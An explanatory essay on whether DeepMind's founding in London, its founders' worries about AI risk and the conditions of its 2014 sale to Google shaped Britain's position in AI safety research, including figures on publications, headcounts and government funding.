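# How DeepMind's founding in London shaped British AI safety research

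## What is the claim, and what is Britain's position in AI safety research?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Google bought the company in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports. In April 2023, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined company, Google DeepMind, had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Its best-known work includes AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the Gemini language models.

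AI safety research aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The field has two branches, technical and strategic. Technical safety research studies how AI systems behave and how to change that behaviour. Its researchers look inside trained networks to find out what drives their answers, test models for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon, and work on training methods that leave a system doing what its makers intended. Strategic safety research, which covers philosophy, forecasting and governance, studies what advanced AI might do to the world, when it might arrive, and what governments and companies should do about it. The technical branch increasingly needs computing power and access to models, while for years people could do strategic work without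 either. Since DeepMind is a machine-learning laboratory, one would expect its influence to show up mainly in the technical branch, and an account of that influence that is true of one branch may well be false of the other.

### The claim in three links

Britain has a reputation as the second centre of AI safety research, after the San Francisco Bay Area. It is also where DeepMind started, and Legg had already warned in public that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It is tempting to treat the second fact as the explanation of the first. Doing so takes three steps:

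1. The founders worried about advanced AI.
2. The worry shaped what the company did in London.
3. What the company did there changed British research outside the company.

Any of these three links can fail on its own. The founders may have been less worried than their most quotable remarks suggest. They may have worried sincerely but run the company much as other founders would have, discussing the worry in interviews without budgeting for it. Or they may have hired a good safety team, but the people who read its papers and built on them were mostly in California. The third link is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence that someone outside the company, such as a student, professor or official, did something they would not otherwise have done.

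DeepMind could also have shaped British safety research without the first two links. Any large laboratory draws machine-learning researchers to a city, and rivals open offices nearby to hire them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have offices in London now. Some of the researchers will move into safety work whatever DeepMind's founders thought about the risk of human extinction. If this is mostly what happened, DeepMind influenced British safety research regardless of its founders' fears, and the claim in its usual form is wrong.

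### Britain's share of the field

How large is the thing that needs explaining? The widest count of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO's *AI safety* covers papers in English from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Papers | Share of all safety papers | Growth, 2019–2024 | Most-cited papers | Share of most-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
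| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 4% |

Britain ranks fourth by number of papers and third by number of most-cited papers, far behind China on both. A paper counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so one paper can count for several countries.

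For *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, ETO trained a machine-learning model to identify safety papers, using a very broad definition that includes security and "related concerns". The model sometimes flags papers that do not belong, and the data leave out work that appeared only in Chinese. Britain ranked third in that edition, ahead of Germany. The two have since changed places, but this means little, because only 117 papers separate them in the newer data and a classifier can easily get that many wrong. In the earlier edition, the United States had 30% of about 45,000 papers, or some 13,500. The newer one drops 2018 and adds the much busier year 2024, yet its American total is only 11,829. The underlying data or the method must have changed between editions, so comparing them does not show that British or American research declined.

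In the newer figures, Britain, the United States and Canada each produce roughly 35 papers per million people, and Australia about 44. On this measure Britain looks like an ordinary rich English-speaking country, with no surplus to attribute to DeepMind or anyone else. That may be an artefact of the broad definition, under which papers on the everyday reliability of machine learning far outnumber those on catastrophic risk. DeepMind is also not named among ETO's ten leading companies. If ETO lists DeepMind's papers under its American owner, some work from London is counted as American.

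Counting people gets closer to the narrower field but involves much more guesswork. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 600 full-time posts worldwide in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author checked team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's publications, then made what they called "an intuitive guess". Readers found one organisation listed twice. Another reader noticed that each revision of the series had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%.

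The analysis doesn't break its figures down by country, but it includes some London organisations. It counts 30 people at Google DeepMind (a commenter thought 40 or more), and the table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists another 19 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and 10 at Conjecture, a small safety company. Together they make 59, or about a tenth of the technical total. This sum leaves out the universities and several smaller groups, and includes any DeepMind safety staff who work abroad, so it is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

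Better numbers are hard to find. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes*, by a contractor who mapped the field for the training programme MATS in spring 2026, gives some of the reasons. The same funder held senior roles at four organisations, so a headcount could include that person four times. A fellowship for young researchers puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI and the rest into pandemics, climate and global health, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count.

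Definitions can change the answer by much more than that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put employment in Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500 jobs, more than ten times the world's safety workforce on the narrow count. Assurance means checking that AI systems work as their sellers promise, and much of it is unrelated to preventing catastrophe.

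### Government money

Britain does stand out in public spending. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to OECD (2026), it was the world's first government-backed AI safety body, and the United States, Japan, Canada and others modelled their own institutes on it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the institute. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package that included a further £120 million.

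The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. The article compares this with £360 million for the British institute, which overstates the gap because the British figure must be a total for several years. Annual funding, before the October increase, is about $80 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American centre. That eight-to-one ratio is still remarkable for a country with a fifth of America's population. The American centre also had no basis in statute yet. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

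China took a different approach. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing Chinese institutions that can represent them abroad. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found that the association had no staff and almost no budget.

These figures don't show that Britain spends more on safety research overall. They compare two government offices, which leaves out nearly all American work, since most of it is done in companies, universities and charities. The Star reports that AISI has roughly 100 employees. Not all of them are researchers, but they outnumber the 59 people at DeepMind, Apollo and Conjecture combined. AISI is only three years old, so much of Britain's present standing is very recent and results from a decision by ministers. DeepMind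 can take credit for that part only if it influenced the decision.

### What "second centre" can mean

The "second centre" claim is wrong if it means the country with the second-largest output, which is China. No figure here supports the claim if it means a near-equal of the Bay Area. The United States publishes nearly five times as many safety papers as Britain, and no British university or company is among ETO's ten most productive organisations, though Oxford made the top ten for highly cited work in the 2018–2023 edition.

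It cannot mean independence either. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get testing access, a strong sign of its standing. But five months later the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, but as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no legal power to compel anyone to share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

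The most plausible reading of the phrase is a more modest one, that AI safety organisations are densely concentrated around London. A frontier AI company, offices of its main rivals, a well-funded government institute, independent testing firms, and two universities with a history of work on existential risk are all within an hour or so of the city. A safety researcher can change jobs there without moving house, as in the Bay Area and few other places. Nobody seems to have made a proper count by city, so this reading rests more on the list of organisations than on any statistic. It is also the reading on which DeepMind's location could have made a difference.

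### Rival explanations

DeepMind is only one possible explanation for Britain's position in AI safety research. Philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran from 2005 to 2024, were writing about existential risk before the company existed. Effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good, grew up largely in Oxford and steered many graduates towards AI. Strong universities would have trained machine-learning researchers without DeepMind, and some of those researchers would have become interested in safety. Donors with technology fortunes funded research posts on both sides of the Atlantic, and may have chosen British ones for reasons unrelated to DeepMind. Since 2023, government money has also created jobs that did not depend on any company.

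These explanations are compatible, and several could be partly right. Sorting them out requires two ideas, the counterfactual and the common cause, which are easiest to see in a simpler case. Suppose a grand hotel opens in a seaside town, and twenty years later the town is full of restaurants. Whether the hotel brought them is a question about a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past event been different. Here, the question is whether the town would have its restaurants today if the owner had built the hotel further up the coast. Now suppose a railway reached the town shortly before the hotel was built, bringing visitors who filled the hotel and also wanted dinner. The railway is then a common cause, an earlier factor that produced both the hotel and the restaurants. The two would rise together and look like cause and effect, even if neither produced the other.

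Influence of this kind is usually a matter of degree. Without DeepMind, Britain might have had less AI safety research, or the same amount ten years later, or less ambitious work. Founding dates help show what DeepMind could have caused. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened five years before DeepMind, so it cannot owe its existence to the company, although it may owe it most of its later audience.

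## What did DeepMind's founders think about the dangers of AI, and why did they start in London?

The claim that DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI is easiest to check for Shane Legg, because he published his views before he had a company to promote. Most of the evidence for Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman comes from interviews and anecdotes from after DeepMind had succeeded. People often quote Legg's warnings as if they were the founders' joint position.

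### Legg's warnings, 2008 to 2011

Legg, a New Zealander, worked as a programmer before going to Switzerland for a doctorate. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI learns to act as well as any general agent could in a huge range of environments, but it needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used the theory to define intelligence, roughly as the ability to achieve goals across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. By this definition, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be powerful whatever its goals were.

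Legg closed his thesis by asking whether building such machines was a good idea. He argued that nobody could be sure every approach would fail and that success would have enormous consequences, though he didn't claim the machines were close. Once someone credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, he thought, a much larger one would soon be built. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The outcome might be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". Legg wanted serious work on the problem to start at once, because moral thinking usually lags far behind technology and he thought it would be too late to think things through by the time intelligent machines looked very likely.

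Legg also listed people who were already doing this. He called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit, perhaps the premier organisation in the area, but noted that its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had not yet published in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. (The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.) He named Nick Bostrom, the director of FHI at Oxford, and Martin Rees at Cambridge among others who had spoken or written about the danger. So Legg knew of the British work two years before DeepMind existed, and he was already worried about AI when he moved to London.

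Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute about how to make AGI safe. In an August 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI", he wrote that the institute, as he understood it, considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a design proved correct in advance, could make it safe. Legg thought that relying on one such project would almost certainly fail. He proposed something like a venture capital firm for AGI, in which a parent organisation would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled and take on others with new ideas. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the effort would switch to making that team's design as safe as possible.

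DeepMind looked more like one of the teams in Legg's plan than like the parent. But the post still matters because the plan left most of the safety work until late.

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London to about 50 people from UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance human beings. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described the last of its 43 slides, which set out a scenario for the early 2020s. It began with three assumptions:

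- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, would be widely available.
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of layered neural network then at the front of research.
- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, meaning learning from reward.

Legg concluded from these that many groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be about a thousand times faster than desktops. He also concluded that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's term for AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes. The danger is that an algorithm almost at human level on a desktop would suddenly get a thousand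 times as much computing power, and nobody would know what it would do.

Legg had some evidence for the assumptions, though it now looks weak. A cut-down version of AIXI had learned to play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple Pac-Man without anyone programming in good strategies. Researchers had also told him that they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning well before 2020.

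Two months later, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average estimate, and was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. A reader, Carl Shulman, objected that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed, and mentioned that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," which suggests that he would have liked more time, even though he founded an AGI company the next year.

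In June 2011, when DeepMind was seven months old, Legg answered emailed questions about AI risk. Assuming no catastrophe halted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. These figures are rough guesses and don't quite fit his earlier ones, which left only about 5% for any date after 2036, but the middle of the forecast hardly moved.

Legg's most quoted remark from that interview, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", answered a question about how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He said he expected humans to die out eventually, probably with technology playing a part, but that extinction within a million years was very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. His figures were for extinction within that year, assuming AI had been done badly, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good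 estimate. He didn't say how likely people were to do AI badly, so the remark doesn't give an overall probability of catastrophe, although people often read it that way.

He was firmer about priorities, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He wanted much more money spent on AI risk, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the study of AI's dangers to remain fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes.

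All this is good evidence that Legg was sincere. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of seeming cranks, so talking openly about superintelligence was bad for a researcher's reputation. But it also appealed to people around the Singularity Institute, who led him to his first investor.

### Can safety wait until people understand AGI?

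Legg said in the 2011 interview that he worked on AGI despite his fears because he saw no other way to learn how to make it safe. When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it a chicken and egg problem. To make a machine safe, one has to know how it will behave, and that depends on how it works. An engineer can't design the brakes for a lift without knowing whether it hangs from a cable or sits on a piston. In 2011 researchers didn't know how a human-level AI would work, or even agree on what intelligence was. Legg allowed that it could be useful to answer some theoretical questions first, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

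This differs from Legg's thesis, in which he wanted serious work to begin immediately. The two positions are compatible, since he made that plea in closing pages that dealt largely with moral and social questions, while the interview question was about mathematical guarantees. Still, his emphasis had moved from preparing early to learning by building, and in the meantime he had started a company to build AI.

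The obvious objection is that if researchers can learn to make AGI safe only by getting close to it, everyone who worries about AGI has a reason to help build it. They would then have to do the safety work in the time between a promising system and a dangerous one, and in Legg's own Halloween scenario that time was short. One of Wood's readers, Dirk Bruere, saw this difficulty within hours of the post. He too thought that Friendly AI could probably come only after people understood AGI, but added that this was possibly too late.

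By 2011, Legg thought that the team who understood the first human-level AGI would probably scale it up to something far beyond human ability before the machine began to improve itself. People would then have a chance to stop before scaling it up. Progress after that could be very fast, he said, or impossible if extra computing power brought steeply diminishing returns. The argument therefore depends on how long people have to decide whether to scale up, and whether those in charge use that time.

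A reader of the interview made a different criticism, that understanding AGI and trying to build it are separate activities. On this view, researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore inside it. This seems right in principle, but researchers have learned most of what they know about large neural networks by training them. That supports Legg's description of how the science works, though it doesn't make the procedure less risky.

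Competition makes AI more dangerous, because a careful team that pauses could be overtaken by a careless one close behind. Legg worried about competition too, but he thought publicity would cause it. By the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race. A successful AGI company could have the same effect, though he didn't mention this.

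DeepMind's early start appears to have helped bring in competition. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind, failed, and in 2015 helped set up OpenAI as its first rival. Someone would probably have started a rival eventually. But if being first helps attract competitors, it is hard to argue that a founder worried about AI makes the world safer just by being first.

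### What Hassabis and Suleyman thought

The best contemporary evidence of Hassabis's views on the dangers of AI is a talk he gave in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), it was the first public mention of the company. In the talk, titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", Hassabis argued that AI researchers should borrow the general methods by which the brain processes information, rather than write all the rules by hand or copy the brain's wiring. In Hodson's account the talk is entirely about how to build AGI, but that is weak evidence that Hassabis wasn't worried, since it was a technical talk and he had gone there mainly to meet an investor.

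Most of the evidence that Hassabis was worried comes from later. Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than 30 hours, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely", and put this down to a fairly religious upbringing. In one of the interviews, Hassabis said that his first office had been a few steps from the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He said this was perfect because "we are the new Manhattan Project", a comparison that could express dread or just ambition. Mallaby also writes that Hassabis hoped a small group of elite scientists, working in seclusion, would build superintelligence safely before anyone else did.

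One story places Hassabis's concern about AI before the sale to Google. In Mallaby's telling, Musk explained that a colony on Mars would save humanity if anything went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that his AI could build its own rocket and follow. If the story is accurate, Hassabis was discussing the danger with outsiders in DeepMind's early years. But it is a polished anecdote about two famous men, and the danger worked well as a sales pitch, since Musk responded by wanting his own AI company. Mallaby also remarked that every early AI lab began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". If so, the sentiment does little to distinguish DeepMind from its later rivals.

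Before working on AI, Suleyman left Oxford and set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, which supported young Muslims in distress. He seems to have left no writing from 2010 like Legg's blog posts. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* (2026) of Mallaby's biography says he never believed in superintelligence and was more interested in what nurses needed from their pagers. He did care about the harm technology could do, and later pressed hard for outside oversight of DeepMind, but his concern was more about accountability than extinction. Legg is therefore the only one of the three founders whose fear of human extinction in 2010 is well documented.

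### Why London?

The simplest explanation for starting in London is that the founders already lived there. Hassabis grew up in north London, ran a video game company called Elixir, and in 2005 began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). Suleyman, a friend from Hassabis's youth, was also from north London. Legg had come to UCL on a research fellowship at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he met Hassabis in 2009. Hodson writes that their first office was the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from the university.

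Legg had come to London for the neuroscience. His supervisor at the Gatsby Unit was Peter Dayan, who studied how the brain learns from reward. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg described what he was learning there as hints for anyone designing an AGI. For instance, if the brain uses reinforcement learning, then it is probably worth building into an AGI. Hassabis's San Francisco talk showed that he thought similarly, and the company they founded specialised in reinforcement learning.

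UCL is therefore a strong candidate for the reason DeepMind began in London. It may also have contributed to Britain's position independently of DeepMind, so anyone tracing that position back to the company could give it too much credit. A university able to attract Legg would have gone on training machine-learning researchers even if he and Hassabis had not started a business.

The founders' own explanations came later and focus on competition. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, quotes Hassabis as saying that there was "a bit of an underdog" in him and that he wanted to show what Britain could do. The main reason, however, was talent that American companies were overlooking. He said he knew that DeepMind would have no competition for four or five years. Around 2016, Suleyman said in Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* that being "somewhat removed" from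 Silicon Valley and its ways had helped the company succeed.

These statements may overstate how deliberately the founders chose London, because successful founders tend to remember their circumstances as strategy. The point about talent has some independent support, since Hodson reports that many early recruits came from Europe, out of reach of Google and Facebook. That shows London worked well, but not that the founders compared it with California in 2010 and chose it for its talent.

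London's weakness was funding. When Hassabis was raising money for Elixir in the late 1990s, Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a self-described venture capitalist in London gave him far too much to drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader. To fund DeepMind, Hassabis went to California. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took him to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis opened with a remark about bishops and knights, then made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. Hodson says Thiel invested £1.4 million out of £2 million. Mallaby says he invested $2 million, roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, for half the company.

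Thiel had doubts about Britain. The site AI Book Review, in its *Book Review* (2026) of Mallaby's biography, reports him as saying that investing in AI in the UK was like investing in Cambodia. He invested anyway, and neither Hodson nor Mallaby mentions a request to move to California when describing how the money was raised. Hodson does write that Hassabis "has always insisted" on keeping DeepMind in London, as he did again when Google bought it, which suggests that someone had questioned the location. An investor may well have proposed a move in private, but with no such demand on record, it would be wrong to present the London office as a victory over Californian investors.

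Thiel wasn't paying for safety either. In a talk at the previous year's summit he had said that his biggest fear was that the singularity, the expected explosion of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. (Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was much more worried about the risk.)

Safety doesn't seem to have played any part in the choice of city. The closest thing to a safety reason is Hassabis's argument, in Ahmed's article, that the people making AI shouldn't all come from "20 square miles of the U.S." because the technology will affect everyone. That is a serious argument about who should decide how AI is used, but he made it in 2026, when explaining why he had stayed in London, and he still called talent the main reason.

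The founders' fears about AI might explain a good deal about DeepMind, but not why it was in Britain. Safety research would have been a good reason to choose the San Francisco Bay Area, which had the Singularity Institute, described by Legg as the premier organisation in the field, and the summit where the founders found their funding. London was an hour from FHI in Oxford, but neither Hassabis nor Suleyman mentions FHI when explaining the choice.

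### Safety work before the sale

Very little safety work is on record from DeepMind's first three years, and none seems to have been published. The company spent those years on reinforcement learning, and at a machine-learning conference in December 2013 it presented a program that had learned to play Atari games. It formed its London safety team, which later became well known, after the sale. Staff may have discussed safety a great deal without publishing anything, and Legg is the most likely to have done so.

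The gap is consistent with Legg's 2009 plan, which kept safety in the background until a design showed promise, but also with a start-up that had £2 million and gave safety no thought. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right, and this weakens the case for the second link in the claim, that the founders' worry shaped what the company did. DeepMind told Hodson in 2019 that "ethics oversight and governance" had been a priority from its earliest days, but this is the company's description of itself, and governance is different from research on how to make AI systems safe.

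The earliest concrete measure anyone has described is a legal agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that, during the year before the acquisition, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior barristers in London, on who would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

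## What did the conditions of the 2014 sale to Google achieve?

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 on three conditions. It would stay in London, nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and an ethics and safety board with outside members would oversee any AGI it built. These were unusual demands from a three-year-old company with about 50 employees and no product. Facebook had offered more money but refused the terms, so the founders accepted a lower price to get them. The conditions are therefore the best evidence so far that the founders' worry shaped what the company did, at least at the time of the sale.

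### Why the founders sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history, traces his change of mind to the price of researchers. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs. They then put themselves up for auction. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind all bid, but DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million.

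According to a source quoted by TheDomains (2014), DeepMind had raised a little over $50 million by the time of its own sale, so Google had paid almost that much for three people.

In Hodson's less desperate account, DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Both accounts can be true if DeepMind could have survived alone but could not have kept its best people once richer companies wanted them. Hassabis also disliked spending his time raising money, as one *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography notes, and a sale would end that.

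By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept restrictions on military use or independent oversight of AGI. Google accepted both. According to a Re/code report reposted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014), Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led the deal himself, and the purchase was largely a way of acquiring talent. That helps explain why such a small company could set terms, since the staff Google wanted could resign.

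Elon Musk tried to prevent the sale. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, and had told Page, a close friend, about the company. When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to put together a rival offer. In an hour-long Skype call, Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, but Hassabis still sold to Google.

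The sale price is still in dispute. Re/code reported $400 million, and Agence France-Presse gave a range of $400 million to $500 million in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites two other reports from the same days, one of more than $500 million and one of £400 million, which was then about $660 million. Hodson later put the price at $600 million and Metz and colleagues at $650 million. The later reporters had more access to people involved, so the true figure is probably near the top of the range. DeepMind had 50 employees, so these prices work out at between $8 million and $13 million per employee, not far below the $15 million per person that Google paid for Hinton and his students. Google seems to have paid the going rate for researchers, and accepting the conditions doesn't appear to have lowered the price.

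Nobody has published the contracts. Metz and colleagues list only the military and oversight conditions, so the promise about London may have been an understanding between Hassabis and Page rather than a written term.

### The ethics and safety board

The ethics board attracted the most attention at the time. Stuart Armstrong, who studied the risks of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, praised it as a positive step. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what DeepMind was so worried about, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to prevent human extinction.

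The ethics board had a stronger legal basis than outsiders knew. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson uncovered in 2019, gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever the company created it. A related arrangement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's source insisted that these terms had solid legal backing.

But the board's powers applied to AGI, which did not yet exist. In the meantime, as far as anyone has reported, the board had no say over what DeepMind researched, whom it hired or which products Google made from its work. Someone would also have had to decide that a system counted as AGI, and it isn't publicly known who. If AI improves gradually, there may never be an obvious time to invoke such a clause.

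The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended, but they agreed on nothing. Isaacson calls it the "first and only meeting" and says Musk decided the whole thing was a sham.

The board would have struggled to provide independent oversight even if its meeting had been friendlier, because of who was on it. Page and Schmidt ran the company the board was meant to restrain. Musk had lost his stake in DeepMind through a sale he had tried to stop, and he and Hoffman later joined the board of OpenAI, DeepMind's first serious rival.

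DeepMind would not say who belonged to the board. In MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis described an internal group of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said that their names would probably come out "shortly". Suleyman still wouldn't name them that December, although he said he wanted to (Nature World News, 2016). Hodson could not get the names in 2019, but a source told him that all three founders were members. These accounts don't seem to describe the group that met at SpaceX. DeepMind may have replaced the original board with another, or Isaacson may be wrong that it met only once. No decision by the board has become public.

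Secrecy defeated much of the board's purpose. An outside member can restrain a company by threatening to resign and explain why, but the threat is weak if the public doesn't know the person was ever a member. Secrecy also meant that academics in Britain, including those at Oxford who had welcomed the board, had nobody to write to and no findings to discuss.

In 2017 DeepMind set up a second ethics body, DeepMind Ethics & Society. It had eight full-time researchers, six independent fellows and nine partner institutions, and it promised to publish all its research, on subjects such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported no sign that the new group would examine DeepMind's own work. Suleyman explained that the older, secret board dealt with the ethics of AGI, which he considered 10 to 30 years away. On that timeline, the board would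 have almost nothing to do for at least a decade.

### How the sale helped create OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released during a lawsuit, shows that the plan for OpenAI was older than the SpaceX meeting. The dates therefore do not support the story that Musk left that meeting disgusted and went off to found OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." On 24 June he proposed a laboratory owned by a foundation, with Musk as one of five people governing it. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day.

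Musk had agreed to help build a competitor seven weeks before he hosted a meeting of DeepMind's ethics and safety board, so the meeting can't have given him the idea, though it may have hardened his opinion of Google.

Musk traces OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Page. Page thought machines overtaking people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and he called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Isaacson places it at his 2013 party. In April 2026 Musk testified that OpenAI existed because of the insult (Fortune, 2026). He was in court against Altman at the time, and it suited him to present OpenAI as having begun with a defence of humanity. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling Page earlier that a "countervailing force" would not have been necessary had Page been less cavalier about safety.

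All of this suggests that the buyer was the main cause. Musk feared a DeepMind owned by Google and run under Page. He also feared DeepMind itself, and told colleagues in February 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. A better-run meeting at SpaceX is unlikely to have changed his mind. A sale to Facebook might well have provoked the same reaction, or Altman might have started a laboratory without Musk. DeepMind's sale was one of several causes of OpenAI's founding, though the emails leave little doubt that it was an important one.

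DeepMind and OpenAI competed for staff from OpenAI's start. On the day of OpenAI's announcement in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to everyone who had joined OpenAI and that its people were cornering researchers at a conference. Two months later, Musk wanted OpenAI to raise its pay because he thought DeepMind would beat it otherwise.

The sale secured the safety board and London base that the founders had asked for, but it also helped bring about a rival in San Francisco, OpenAI. In 2021 about 15 of OpenAI's engineers and scientists, unhappy with its commercial direction, left to start Anthropic, also in the Bay Area. Both companies became large employers of safety researchers, so the sale probably did more for safety research in California than in London. Some of the benefit later reached London, when both companies opened offices there.

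### The talks on independence, 2016 to 2021

The founders kept seeking outside oversight after the SpaceX meeting. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes negotiations between 2016 and 2019 over a new nine-member governing board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independents.

With five votes needed for a majority, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could win a dispute without persuading at least two of the three independents. That would have been a large gain for DeepMind, a wholly owned subsidiary, but hard for Alphabet to accept, because it would have given outsiders the deciding vote over a business it already owned and paid for.

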